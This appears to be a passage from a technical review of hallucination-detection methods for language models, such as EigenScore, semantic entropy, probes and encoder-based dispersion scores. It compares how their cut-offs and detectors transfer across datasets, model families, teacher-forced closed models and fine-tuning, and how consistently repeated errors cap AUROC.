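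In Gao and colleagues' results, semantic entropy beats EigenScore in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.16, whereas the two are nearly level in Wang and colleagues' results. Gao and colleagues studied sentence-length answers and labelled them with a judge model, and both choices probably favour semantic entropy because it ignores phrasing. They also tested a black-box version of EigenScore, which doesn't need the answering model's hidden states. It did better than the original in seven of the eight comparisons, so EigenScore's performance on these datasets isn't good evidence for a special signal in the hidden states.

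These three studies recompute AUROC on each dataset, so they are evidence that the ranking transfers. They don't test whether a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA would work on medical questions or summaries.

### Taking the cut-off to new questions

*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports such a test for semantic entropy. It chooses the cut-off that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on one question-answering dataset, then applies it unchanged to three others. The test covers 96 such transfers, across four model families and two ways of labelling the answers. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of correct answers passed, so guessing gives 50%.

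Semantic entropy averaged 64.5%. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 and its scores for wrong and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible cut-off gives about 68%. Semantic entropy therefore still worked on the new questions, though only modestly. The paper's own score, which uses the token probabilities of a single answer, averaged 69.3%. Its averages for pairs of source and target sets ranged from 62.4% to 75.1%, so even the better method's results depended heavily on the pair.

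*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested methods that score the individual claims in a long answer and found that, in most cases, a cut-off from another dataset performed almost as well as one chosen on the target dataset. Dividing answers into claims may help because claims have a similar length and form whether they come from a short biography or a long one. The cut-offs didn't transfer as reliably between scoring methods, whose scores have different distributions.

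These findings don't automatically apply to EigenScore. Semantic entropy based on the frequencies of ten answers always lies between 0 and 2.30, and rewording an answer shouldn't change the score if the grouping works. EigenScore also changes with the number of different wordings and the length of the hidden-state vectors. Its cut-off can therefore fail in more ways on new questions, but the formula doesn't determine how large those failures would be.

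### Trained detectors

Probes have a different problem because they must apply weights learned from labelled examples to new questions. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied several detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled responses based on supplied material. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data.

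One of the detectors, ReDeEP, combines measures of how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its stored knowledge alters the hidden states. With Llama-2 7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.732 on all of RAGTruth, but 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on text from structured data. The overall figure is higher than any of the three because the tasks have different error rates. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts written from structured data, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

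With those error rates, a score that only identified the task would have an AUROC of 0.72 on an equal mixture of summaries and texts written from structured data. On the real test set, Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that labels every text written from structured data a hallucination and everything else correct, and its AUROC was 0.712. They also found that a linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the hidden states, because its prompts contain data in a distinctive format. A detector can therefore score well on the mixture by identifying the task.

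Consistency scores could benefit from the same effect. If one task has both longer answers and more errors, EigenScore will tend to rate its answers as more suspect, so pooling the tasks will raise the AUROC. The three comparisons above avoid this by reporting each set separately.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, logistic regression on the hidden states fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and Azaria and Mitchell's network fell from 0.749 to 0.552. Some of the apparent loss comes from an inflated starting score, since logistic regression scored only 0.638 to 0.690 on the separate RAGTruth tasks. Even so, a detector that scores 0.514 is almost useless.

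Consistency scores have no learned weights, so this collapse isn't evidence against them. Another of their experiments is more relevant because it tests ReDeEP, which doesn't learn a classifier from labels but does have settings that researchers tune for each dataset. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, ReDeEP's AUROC for Llama-3 8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the Dolly settings lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.754 to 0.723. A method without trained weights can therefore still fail because its settings don't transfer. The layer comparisons for effective rank suggest that consistency scores are less fragile, but those comparisons cover only question answering.

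### Why some probes transfer

Simhi and colleagues found much better transfer between prompts. They trained linear probes to distinguish correct answers from errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer. Some prompts asked for truthful answers, some adopted a persona, and others described a weak student taking a test. On Llama-3.1-8B with TriviaQA, when a probe was tested on a kind of prompt it hadn't been trained on, it scored less than five percentage points below a probe trained on that kind.

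The prompts changed which questions the model got wrong. Any two kinds of prompt shared only 29% to 47% of their combined errors. However, the model, the pool of questions and the short answer format stayed the same, and the researchers balanced the numbers of wrong and correct answers where they had enough examples. The result is good evidence that a probe can still work when the instructions change, and it doesn't conflict with the failure to transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD. It doesn't test multi-sample scores, because the probes read one answer and the experiment didn't measure how the prompts affected disagreement among samples.

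Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, made a larger change. They trained a small network on features of a single answer, including how its hidden states change from layer to layer, and moved it between languages and question sets. They used TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a set of Arabic questions. GPT-4o labelled the answers. The AUROCs below are averages over their six models:

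| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.650 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.584 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| HalluScore | 0.588 | 0.676 | 0.681 |

Changing the language of the same questions reduced detection performance more, on average, than changing the questions within Arabic. But results varied widely between models. Moving from English to Arabic gave an AUROC of 0.780 with Phi-4-mini and 0.433 with SILMA-9B.

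For four of the six models, training on Arabic TruthfulQA gave better results on HalluScore than training on HalluScore itself, but these gains are too uncertain to show that training on different questions helps. The test set has only 206 questions, and nearly all the answers are wrong. Phi-4-mini's published F1 score is 97.77%, with no variation over six runs, which is exactly what a detector would get by flagging every answer if 197 of the 206 answers were wrong. The model's rise from 0.570 to 0.718 would then depend on just nine correct answers. The same calculation gives 12 correct answers for Aya and 16 for SILMA, two of the other models that improved.

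Token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately in each language before applying the network. This requires a batch of answers in the new language but no correctness labels. Consistency scores such as EigenScore could also be ranked within each domain without labels, but this would hide a real increase in the share of errors.

### Asking the model about truth

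*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a method intended to make probes less dependent on the topic. PRISM places a statement inside a question such as "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" and then reads the hidden state of the last token. The question is meant to make this vector contain more information about truth and less about the topic.

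One study tested whether models represent truth the same way across six topics, including cities, animals and inventions. For each topic, it subtracted the average vector of false statements from the average vector of true ones. If the representation is the same, the six differences should point in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between two topics was 0.46 without the question and 0.79 with a simple version of it. For cities and inventions, the least similar pair without the question, it rose from 0.25 to 0.85.

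Adding a question also improved the probes. When Zhang and colleagues trained Azaria and Mitchell's network on one topic and tested it on the others, the question raised its average accuracy with Llama-2 7B from 65.6% to 77.4%. They chose the question's wording using labelled statements from all six topics, including those used for testing, so the transfer wasn't completely blind. This probably made little difference, because all ten candidate wordings raised a simpler probe's accuracy from 56% to between 69% and 77%.

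With PRISM, a network trained on plain affirmative statements reached 73% accuracy on negated statements but only 53% on statements joined by "or". The same experiment tested an untrained score based on the average probability of a statement's tokens. With a cut-off chosen on affirmative statements, this score was right only 41% of the time on negated ones. A badly placed cut-off alone could reduce accuracy to about 50% on this balanced set, so more false statements than true ones must have scored above the cut-off. One likely reason is that the model gives a higher probability to the last word of "Paris is not in France", which is false, than to the last word of "Paris is not in Japan", which is true.

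These results don't show whether PRISM would help a multi-sample score. Someone could put each sampled answer into the question and compare the resulting vectors, but that might remove the differences EigenScore relies on. If the vectors mainly represented whether each answer was true, the vectors for five different false answers could be close together.

### Learning to predict disagreement

Semantic entropy probes are more closely related to consistency scores, because they learn to predict high or low disagreement instead of correctness. The boundary between high and low comes from the training questions. Kossen and colleagues choose the boundary that minimizes the total squared distance between the entropies and their group's average. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, it would fall between 0.3 and 1.5. On a set of more open questions, an entropy of 1.5 might be normal even for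 correct answers, but a probe moved to that set would keep the old boundary as well as its weights.

Kossen and colleagues argue that disagreement should be easier to find in the hidden states than correctness, because disagreement is a property of the model itself while correctness depends on facts outside it. They report that in experiments on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open, probes trained on disagreement generalised better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness. This supports the idea that information about disagreement is less tied to a particular set of questions, though all four datasets consist of factual questions. Methods that sampled several answers performed better still.

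The advantage may not extend to every mixture of tasks. On RAGTruth, Dubanowska and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.714 for a semantic entropy probe, almost the same as the 0.712 for their rule that uses only the task type.

A semantic entropy probe can fail on new questions in two ways. It may wrongly predict how much the sampled answers would disagree, or it may predict this well on questions where disagreement doesn't indicate error, as with the noble gases. Sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred new questions would reveal the first failure without correctness labels. Detecting the second requires labels, and only the second would also affect EigenScore and the other scores that measure disagreement directly.

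## What happens when the model changes

A consistency score depends on the sampled answers and the vectors that represent them, and a new model changes both. Researchers can get the vectors in three ways. They can take them from the new model's hidden states and apply the same formula. If they can't access those states, they can pass the finished answers through a second language model and use its hidden states, a technique called teacher forcing. Or they can turn every model's answers into vectors with a single text encoder.

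### Recomputing the score inside the new model

Two models can store the same information along different directions in their hidden-state spaces. A probe's learned weights would then point the wrong way in the second model, but a consistency score might not change at all. In the simplest case, each vector $z$ in the first model corresponds to $Qz$ in the second, where $Q$ is a rotation. The inner products between the answers stay the same:

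$$(QZ)^\top(QZ) = Z^\top Q^\top Q Z = Z^\top Z$$

Rotation also preserves the distances between vectors, so effective rank doesn't change. AvgWD and EigenWD don't change either, apart from small errors introduced by their random projection. EigenScore would change, though usually only slightly, because $J_d$ subtracts an average that depends on the choice of coordinates. A probe that computed $w \cdot z$ in the first model would compute $w \cdot Qz$ in the second, which for a typical rotation is almost unrelated to the original value.

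Real models differ by more than a rotation, but Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, found the contrast that this argument predicts. They trained four ordinary detectors on two model families and tested them on a third. The four included a semantic entropy probe and Azaria and Mitchell's network, and their average AUROCs were between 0.498 and 0.518, which is chance. EigenScore, recomputed inside each model, did much better. These are its averages over seven benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics, programming and tool use:

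| Model (size in billions of parameters) | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.676 | 0.697 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.702 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.685 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.688 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.697 | 0.712 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.683 | 0.695 |

All 56 EigenScore results, one for each combination of model and benchmark, are between 0.651 and 0.710. On Llama-3.3-70B they are between 0.670 and 0.710, so model size is unlikely to explain the much lower results that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported for it. Semantic entropy has a higher average than EigenScore on all eight models.

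Ding and colleagues also tested their scores on five models, with these average AUROCs over four tasks:

| Model | AvgWD | EigenWD | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 0.704 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.691 |
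| Qwen3-32B | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.685 |

In both studies, EigenScore's average varies by less than 0.03 between models. Its results differ more between the studies, which share three models and the CoQA questions. On CoQA, Ding and colleagues report higher EigenScore results than Deng and colleagues, by 0.077 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.046 for Qwen3-8B. Ding and colleagues used ROUGE labels for CoQA, while Deng and colleagues used a judge model and counted refusals as truthful. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

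Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore worked best on average with LLaMA-13B, followed by LLaMA-7B and then OPT-6.7B, and concluded that more powerful models allow better detection. Later results don't support a general rule. Llama-3.3-70B has the best EigenScore average in the first table above, but the three Llama models there come from different releases, and the two Ministral models score about the same. Ding and colleagues got the best EigenScore results with Llama-2-7B, the oldest of their five models. Wang and colleagues got a slightly lower average for effective rank with Llama-2 13B than with the 7B version. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to detect.

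The experiments on models' own hidden states cover models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all with public weights. They include models trained only to continue text, such as LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, and chat models, such as those tested by Wang and colleagues. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

### Why the best score may differ between model families

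In Ding and colleagues' table, EigenWD has a higher average than AvgWD on the three Llama models and a lower one on the two Qwen models. The averages differ by at most 0.012, but AvgWD leads in all eight combinations of Qwen model and task, while EigenWD leads in nine of the twelve Llama combinations and ties in one.

Ding and colleagues suggest that an uncertain Llama model's answers tend to fall into several separate groups, which EigenWD measures, while an uncertain Qwen model's answers are farther apart, which AvgWD measures. They didn't test this, for example by counting the groups. The difference could also arise if vector lengths vary more from question to question in Llama models, which would make AvgWD less accurate because it compares raw distances between questions. Rescaling every vector to length 1 and recomputing AvgWD would test that explanation.

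AvgWD's lead on Qwen3-8B disappears at a temperature of 0.9. The apparent difference between model families could therefore partly reflect how varied each model's answers are at 0.5, the temperature used in the main experiments.

The difference between the two scores hardly matters to someone choosing one for an untested model. On each of the five models, AvgWD's average AUROC is at most 0.011 below that of the better score.

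### Reading one model's answers with another

Developers of closed models don't give hidden states to outside researchers, who therefore can't compute consistency scores from these models' own vectors. With teacher forcing, the closed model still writes the sampled answers, but a second model, called the teacher, then processes them. The teacher receives each next token from the existing answer instead of choosing its own. Researchers compute the score from the teacher's hidden states, but it still measures disagreement among the closed model's answers.

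Ding and colleagues used this method on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat, with three smaller models as teachers. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions, as well as NQ-Open and MATH-500. These are the AUROCs with ten answers per question:

| Answers from | Questions | Teacher | EigenWD | Effective rank | EigenScore | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | Semantic entropy |
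|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | SciQ | Llama-2-7B | 0.603 | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o mini | SciQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.611 | 0.615 | 0.604 | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o mini | SciQ | Qwen3-8B | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.654 | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o mini | NQ-Open | Llama-2-7B | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.568 | 0.639 | 0.628 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4o mini | NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.630 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.628 | 0.580 |
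| GPT-4o mini | NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 0.661 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4o mini | MATH-500 | Llama-2-7B | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.631 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o mini | MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.833 | 0.756 | 0.679 | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o mini | MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.680 | 0.781 | 0.621 | 0.660 | 0.780 | 0.569 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | SciQ | Llama-2-7B | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.492 | 0.598 |
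| DeepSeek-Chat | SciQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.599 | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.492 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | SciQ | Qwen3-8B | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.593 | 0.492 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | NQ-Open | Llama-2-7B | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.609 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.545 | 0.680 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.508 | 0.680 | 0.711 |
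| DeepSeek-Chat | MATH-500 | Llama-2-7B | 0.889 | 0.876 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 0.834 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.874 | 0.817 | 0.638 | 0.547 | 0.834 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.747 | 0.801 | 0.580 | 0.495 | 0.834 | 0.600 |

Lexical similarity and semantic entropy compare only the text, so they don't change with the teacher. EigenWD has the best result in eleven of the eighteen rows and the worst in one.

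In their main text, Ding and colleagues highlight the results for DeepSeek-Chat's answers with Llama-2-7B as the teacher. The average AUROC over the three question sets is 0.774 for EigenWD, 0.732 for effective rank and 0.582 for EigenScore. This is EigenScore's worst setting. On the same answers, it averages 0.679 with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher and 0.664 with Qwen3-8B. Over all eighteen rows, the averages are 0.712 for EigenWD, 0.700 for effective rank and 0.632 for EigenScore.

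EigenScore matched effective rank when both used a model's own states, but it does much worse when both use a teacher's. A mismatch between the teacher and the answering model can't fully explain this, because effective rank and EigenWD use the same teacher and do much better. Effective rank also uses only the last token's vector, and it reaches 0.876 on DeepSeek-Chat's mathematics answers, where EigenScore reaches 0.559, so the reason can't be that one vector holds too little information about a long solution.

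Sampling more answers helps EigenScore only a little. With 20 answers instead of ten, it gains 0.07 on average on MATH-500, but its overall average rises only to 0.652, compared with 0.712 for effective rank. For DeepSeek-Chat on NQ-Open with Llama-2-7B as the teacher, EigenScore's AUROC falls from 0.609 with ten answers to 0.500 with 15 and is 0.542 with 20.

The remaining possible explanations are differences between the formulas, and the most plausible is that EigenScore is sensitive to vector length. A model's own solutions may usually end in similar ways, whereas the teacher processes another model's endings, such as a closing bracket or an unfamiliar formatting mark. If the vectors for those tokens differ greatly in length, they would disturb EigenScore more than effective rank. Ding and colleagues don't report the lengths, and their teacher-forcing results leave out AvgWD, which differences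 in length would also affect. Recomputing EigenScore with all vectors scaled to the same length would show whether this is the cause.

The table also helps explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. On DeepSeek-Chat's mathematics answers, EigenWD has an AUROC of 0.889 and 0.874 with the two Llama teachers but 0.747 with Qwen3-8B. The AUROC also drops with Qwen3-8B on GPT-4o mini's answers. All three teachers read identical answers, so the drop must come from how Qwen3-8B represents them rather than from variation in the answering model's samples. This supports the idea that the vectors contribute to the difference between the model families, though there is no such drop on the other two question sets.

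It is less clear how much the teacher's hidden states add beyond the text itself. On mathematics, word overlap alone reaches 0.780 and 0.834, and answer length could account for part of the signal. For GPT-4o mini on SciQ and NQ-Open, no hidden-state score beats word overlap by more than 0.034. The best evidence for the method comes from DeepSeek-Chat on NQ-Open, where EigenWD beats semantic entropy by 0.054 to 0.075 with every teacher.

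These comparisons have further weaknesses. GPT-4o mini labelled the MATH-500 answers, including its own. The results also have no error bars, and strong models make few mistakes on some datasets, which makes AUROC estimates less precise. If DeepSeek-Chat got 50 of the 500 mathematics problems wrong, an AUROC of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The gap between EigenScore and effective rank on those problems is far larger than that, but the gap between effective rank and EigenWD with Llama-2-7B is not.

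### Training a detector to work on unseen models

Deng and colleagues mainly aimed to train a detector that would work on a new model family without new labels. Their detector, CHORD, uses the hidden states of a single answer, so it doesn't measure agreement between samples. It is still relevant because, like consistency scores, it depends on relations between vectors.

One study first tested whether relations within a model's hidden states are more alike across models than the hidden-state vectors themselves. For each of 5,000 question–answer pairs, the researchers found the ten most similar pairs according to one model's vectors, then according to another's. The two lists shared only 3% to 11% of their entries when the comparison used raw hidden states, but 17% to 30% when it summarised each answer by the distances between its token vectors. About 0.2% would be expected by chance. A detector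 trained on raw states in one model scored 0.47 to 0.52 in another, while one trained on relations between layers, tokens and parts of each vector scored 0.69 to 0.73.

CHORD learns which of these relations matter. It pads the vectors to the same length across models, then divides each into blocks. Each block of each selected token at each selected layer becomes a node in a graph, and every pair of nodes has a connection that encodes their relative positions, cosine similarity and distance. A small neural network uses this graph to estimate the probability that the answer is truthful. Training repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favours changes that also improve detection on that model.

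On model families absent from training, CHORD averaged an AUROC of 0.804. InterrogateLLM, which tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, averaged 0.715, the best of the methods that needed no training. CHORD scored highest on all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Removing either of its main components lowered its average, to 0.708 without the learned relations and to 0.727 without a held-out model during training.

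Deng and colleagues also tested detectors on new benchmarks while keeping the model fixed. The ordinary trained detectors scored 0.637 to 0.680, well above their near-chance results on new model families. Changing the model therefore seems to hurt trained detectors more than changing the questions. CHORD averaged 0.780 on new benchmarks, but Deng and colleagues caution that they didn't test a new model and a new benchmark together. CHORD needs the new model's hidden states, so it can't be used on a closed model. The published results also don't include a test of a shared cut-off.

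### One text encoder for every model

A text encoder turns a finished answer into a vector without using the model that wrote it. If two models give the same ten answers, any score based only on the encoder's vectors is the same for both, while scores computed from each model's own hidden states can differ. An encoder therefore removes one obstacle to reusing a cut-off on another model, although models may still differ in how long or varied their correct answers are.

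Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, propose a simple score of this kind. They sample ten answers at temperature 1, convert each into a vector of 384 numbers with a small encoder, and scale every vector $u_i$ to length 1. The radial dispersion score adds up the distances of the ten vectors from their mean $\bar u$:

$$\mathrm{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert_1$$

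The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. A second version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it.

They also provide a direct test of whether the answering model's own states are useful, by computing EigenScore from hidden states and again from the encoder's vectors. These are the average AUROCs for Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B:

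| Questions | EigenScore, own hidden states | EigenScore, text encoder | Radial dispersion, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| SciQ | 0.593 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Arithmetic | 0.695 | 0.849 | 0.873 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.639 | 0.895 | 0.900 |

The encoder version does better in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, averaging 0.782 against 0.636. Nguyen and colleagues give no hidden-state result for a fourth model, Gemma2-9B, because they say the Gemma family doesn't expose its hidden states. Gemma2-9B's weights are public, however, so the obstacle was more likely the software they used.

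This may be weaker evidence against using hidden states than it looks, because the formula is in doubt. Nguyen and colleagues define EigenScore as the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, whereas Chen and colleagues average their logarithms. The two formulas can rank the same sets of answers differently. For ten invented paraphrases with a cosine of 0.99 between all pairs, the sum is 0.009, and for two unrelated answers repeated five times each, it is 0.5. The sum therefore ranks the unrelated answers as more suspect, but the average of the logarithms ranks the paraphrases as more suspect. The comparison may also have changed both the scaling and the source of the vectors, since the encoder's vectors all have length 1, while hidden states vary in length unless someone rescales them.

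The result also depends on the number of sampled answers. With Falcon3-7B on GPQA, the encoder version of EigenScore performs slightly better with ten answers, but the hidden-state version does better with 40 (0.669 versus 0.636). On SVAMP, the encoder version keeps a large lead at every sample size.

In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a formula much closer to Chen and colleagues'. They sample 20 answers, convert them into vectors with a separate encoder, scale these to length 1, reduce each to 20 numbers, and take the log-determinant of the matrix of inner products. On 5,000 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.2-1B, half of them wrong, this method had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity.

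Li and colleagues set the small constant in their formula to $10^{-10}$, compared with 0.001 in EigenScore. They say that it doesn't affect the measurement, but it must when answers repeat. Each exact repeat adds about −10 to the determinant's base-10 logarithm, while a distinct answer with an eigenvalue of 0.1 adds only −1. Semantic volume is therefore even closer than EigenScore to a count of distinct wordings. Li and colleagues also take their labels from ROUGE, which tends to favour such scores.

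Li and colleagues report that larger encoders did little to improve their results, and that most methods detected hallucinations slightly less well when a larger model generated the answers. Their main comparison doesn't include EigenScore, so it doesn't show whether a hidden-state method would have done better.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues, like those Gao and colleagues got with a black-box EigenScore, suggest that much of the useful signal is already in the answers' text. Hidden states may still add something. AvgWD, computed from each model's own states, beat Ding and colleagues' two text-based scores by about 0.02 on average. But AvgWD wasn't run on an encoder's vectors, so the gain could come from comparing answers token by token rather than from the hidden states.

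### Fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning

A model can also change through fine-tuning, which trains it further on new examples. Parameter-efficient methods do this by training only a small set of weights. Fine-tuning can change both which answers the model samples and the hidden states it computes for a given answer.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on three question-answering sets and tested seven detectors before and after. The detectors didn't include a hidden-state consistency score, but three of them compare sampled answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B, with the fine-tuned columns averaging three parameter-efficient methods:

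| Detector | NQ-Open, original | NQ-Open, fine-tuned | TriviaQA, original | TriviaQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.864 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.742 | 0.762 | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.846 | 0.826 |

The scores that compare answers improved, while average token entropy became slightly less useful. Across the three models, accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points on NQ-Open and 2.6 to 6.1 on TriviaQA. Training all the weights produced the same general pattern. The labels are better than those in many earlier studies, since five people checked 100 of the judge model's decisions and agreed with 99.

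Hu and colleagues found that detectors that compare samples tended to do better when answer lengths varied less. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a consistent format and so removes irrelevant differences between answers. However, adding short-answer examples to the prompt didn't reduce the variation in length or improve detection in the same way. Format and detection are therefore associated, but it hasn't been established that format causes the improvement.

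If the explanation is right, EigenScore could benefit even more than semantic entropy, because it is more sensitive to wording. Its old cut-off would probably still need replacing. Correct answers in a more uniform format would have lower scores, but wrong answers might too, and they could then fall below the cut-off. The effect on the hidden states themselves is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues trained linear probes to identify correct answers from hidden states, and fine-tuning gave mixed results.

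Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, changes every sampled text without changing the weights. Two samples might both end in "42" after different calculations. Their last-token vectors would differ because each depends on all the preceding tokens, so EigenScore would not count the two answers as a repeat. A text-based method can avoid this by comparing only the final answers.

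Results on mathematics suggest that chain-of-thought prompting affects how well EigenScore works. On SVAMP, Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of ten samples that differed from the most common answer, which had AUROCs of 0.849 to 0.944 on four models. EigenScore, which uses the models' hidden states, had AUROCs of 0.608 to 0.666 on the three models where they could compute it. They didn't compare prompts with and without reasoning, so we can't attribute the gap to chain-of-thought prompting alone. But longer answers raise EigenScore, so a cut-off set on short direct answers would be a poor choice for a model told to show its work.

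## Wrong answers that the model repeats consistently

A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer in every sample, as LLaMA-7B did when asked about the Stanley Cup, and a score based only on agreement can't detect these errors. The share of such errors differs between models, questions and temperatures, so a detector can do worse in a new setting even if it measures disagreement as well as before.

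### A limit on AUROC

Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers that score like correct ones, and suppose that every other wrong answer scores above every correct one. AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random correct one. With probability $1-q$, the wrong answer is one that varies, and the detector orders the pair properly. With probability $q$ it is a repeated error, and the order is a coin toss:

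$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.2$ the AUROC is 0.9, and with $q = 0.6$ it is 0.7. The drop occurs because the new model repeats more of its errors, not because its hidden states contain less information. A new cut-off wouldn't help, because any cut-off that passes all the correct answers misses 20% of the errors in the first setting and 60% in the second.

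Real detectors usually have an AUROC below $1-q/2$ because they don't separate the varying errors perfectly. Variation among correct answers can also lower the AUROC. If a repeated error always gets the minimum score but a fifth of correct answers score higher, the AUROC for repeated errors alone is 0.4. Effective rank is exactly 1, its minimum, for any set of identical answers, so its AUROC can't exceed $1-q/2$ when the repeated errors are identical word for word. EigenScore could exceed this limit because it gives higher scores to identical answers with longer vectors, but only if wrong answers tended to have longer vectors than correct ones.

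### How the share changes with model size

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in nine models. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gives it at temperature 0 and then gives an answer with the same meaning in all of 15 samples at temperature 0.5. A separate model tests whether each pair of answers implies each other. These are the counts for TriviaQA, with $q$ and the limit calculated from them:

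| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | q | 1 − q/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% | 0.90 |
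| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% | 0.85 |

Larger models make far fewer errors that vary, while the number of self-consistent errors stays about the same or grows. From Llama 8B to 70B, both numbers fall, but the varying errors fall faster, so $q$ still rises. The exact shares are less certain than the trend, because elsewhere in the paper Tan and colleagues give 4,638 self-consistent errors for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA instead of 6,531, which would lower its $q$ to about 14%.

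The definition is strict, since a single different answer among the 15 excludes an error. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples, but a 60% chance of repeating it in all ten if only ten are drawn. A detector that draws ten answers will therefore encounter somewhat more unanimous errors than the table shows. The difference is probably small overall, because Tan and colleagues found that the number of unanimous errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten.

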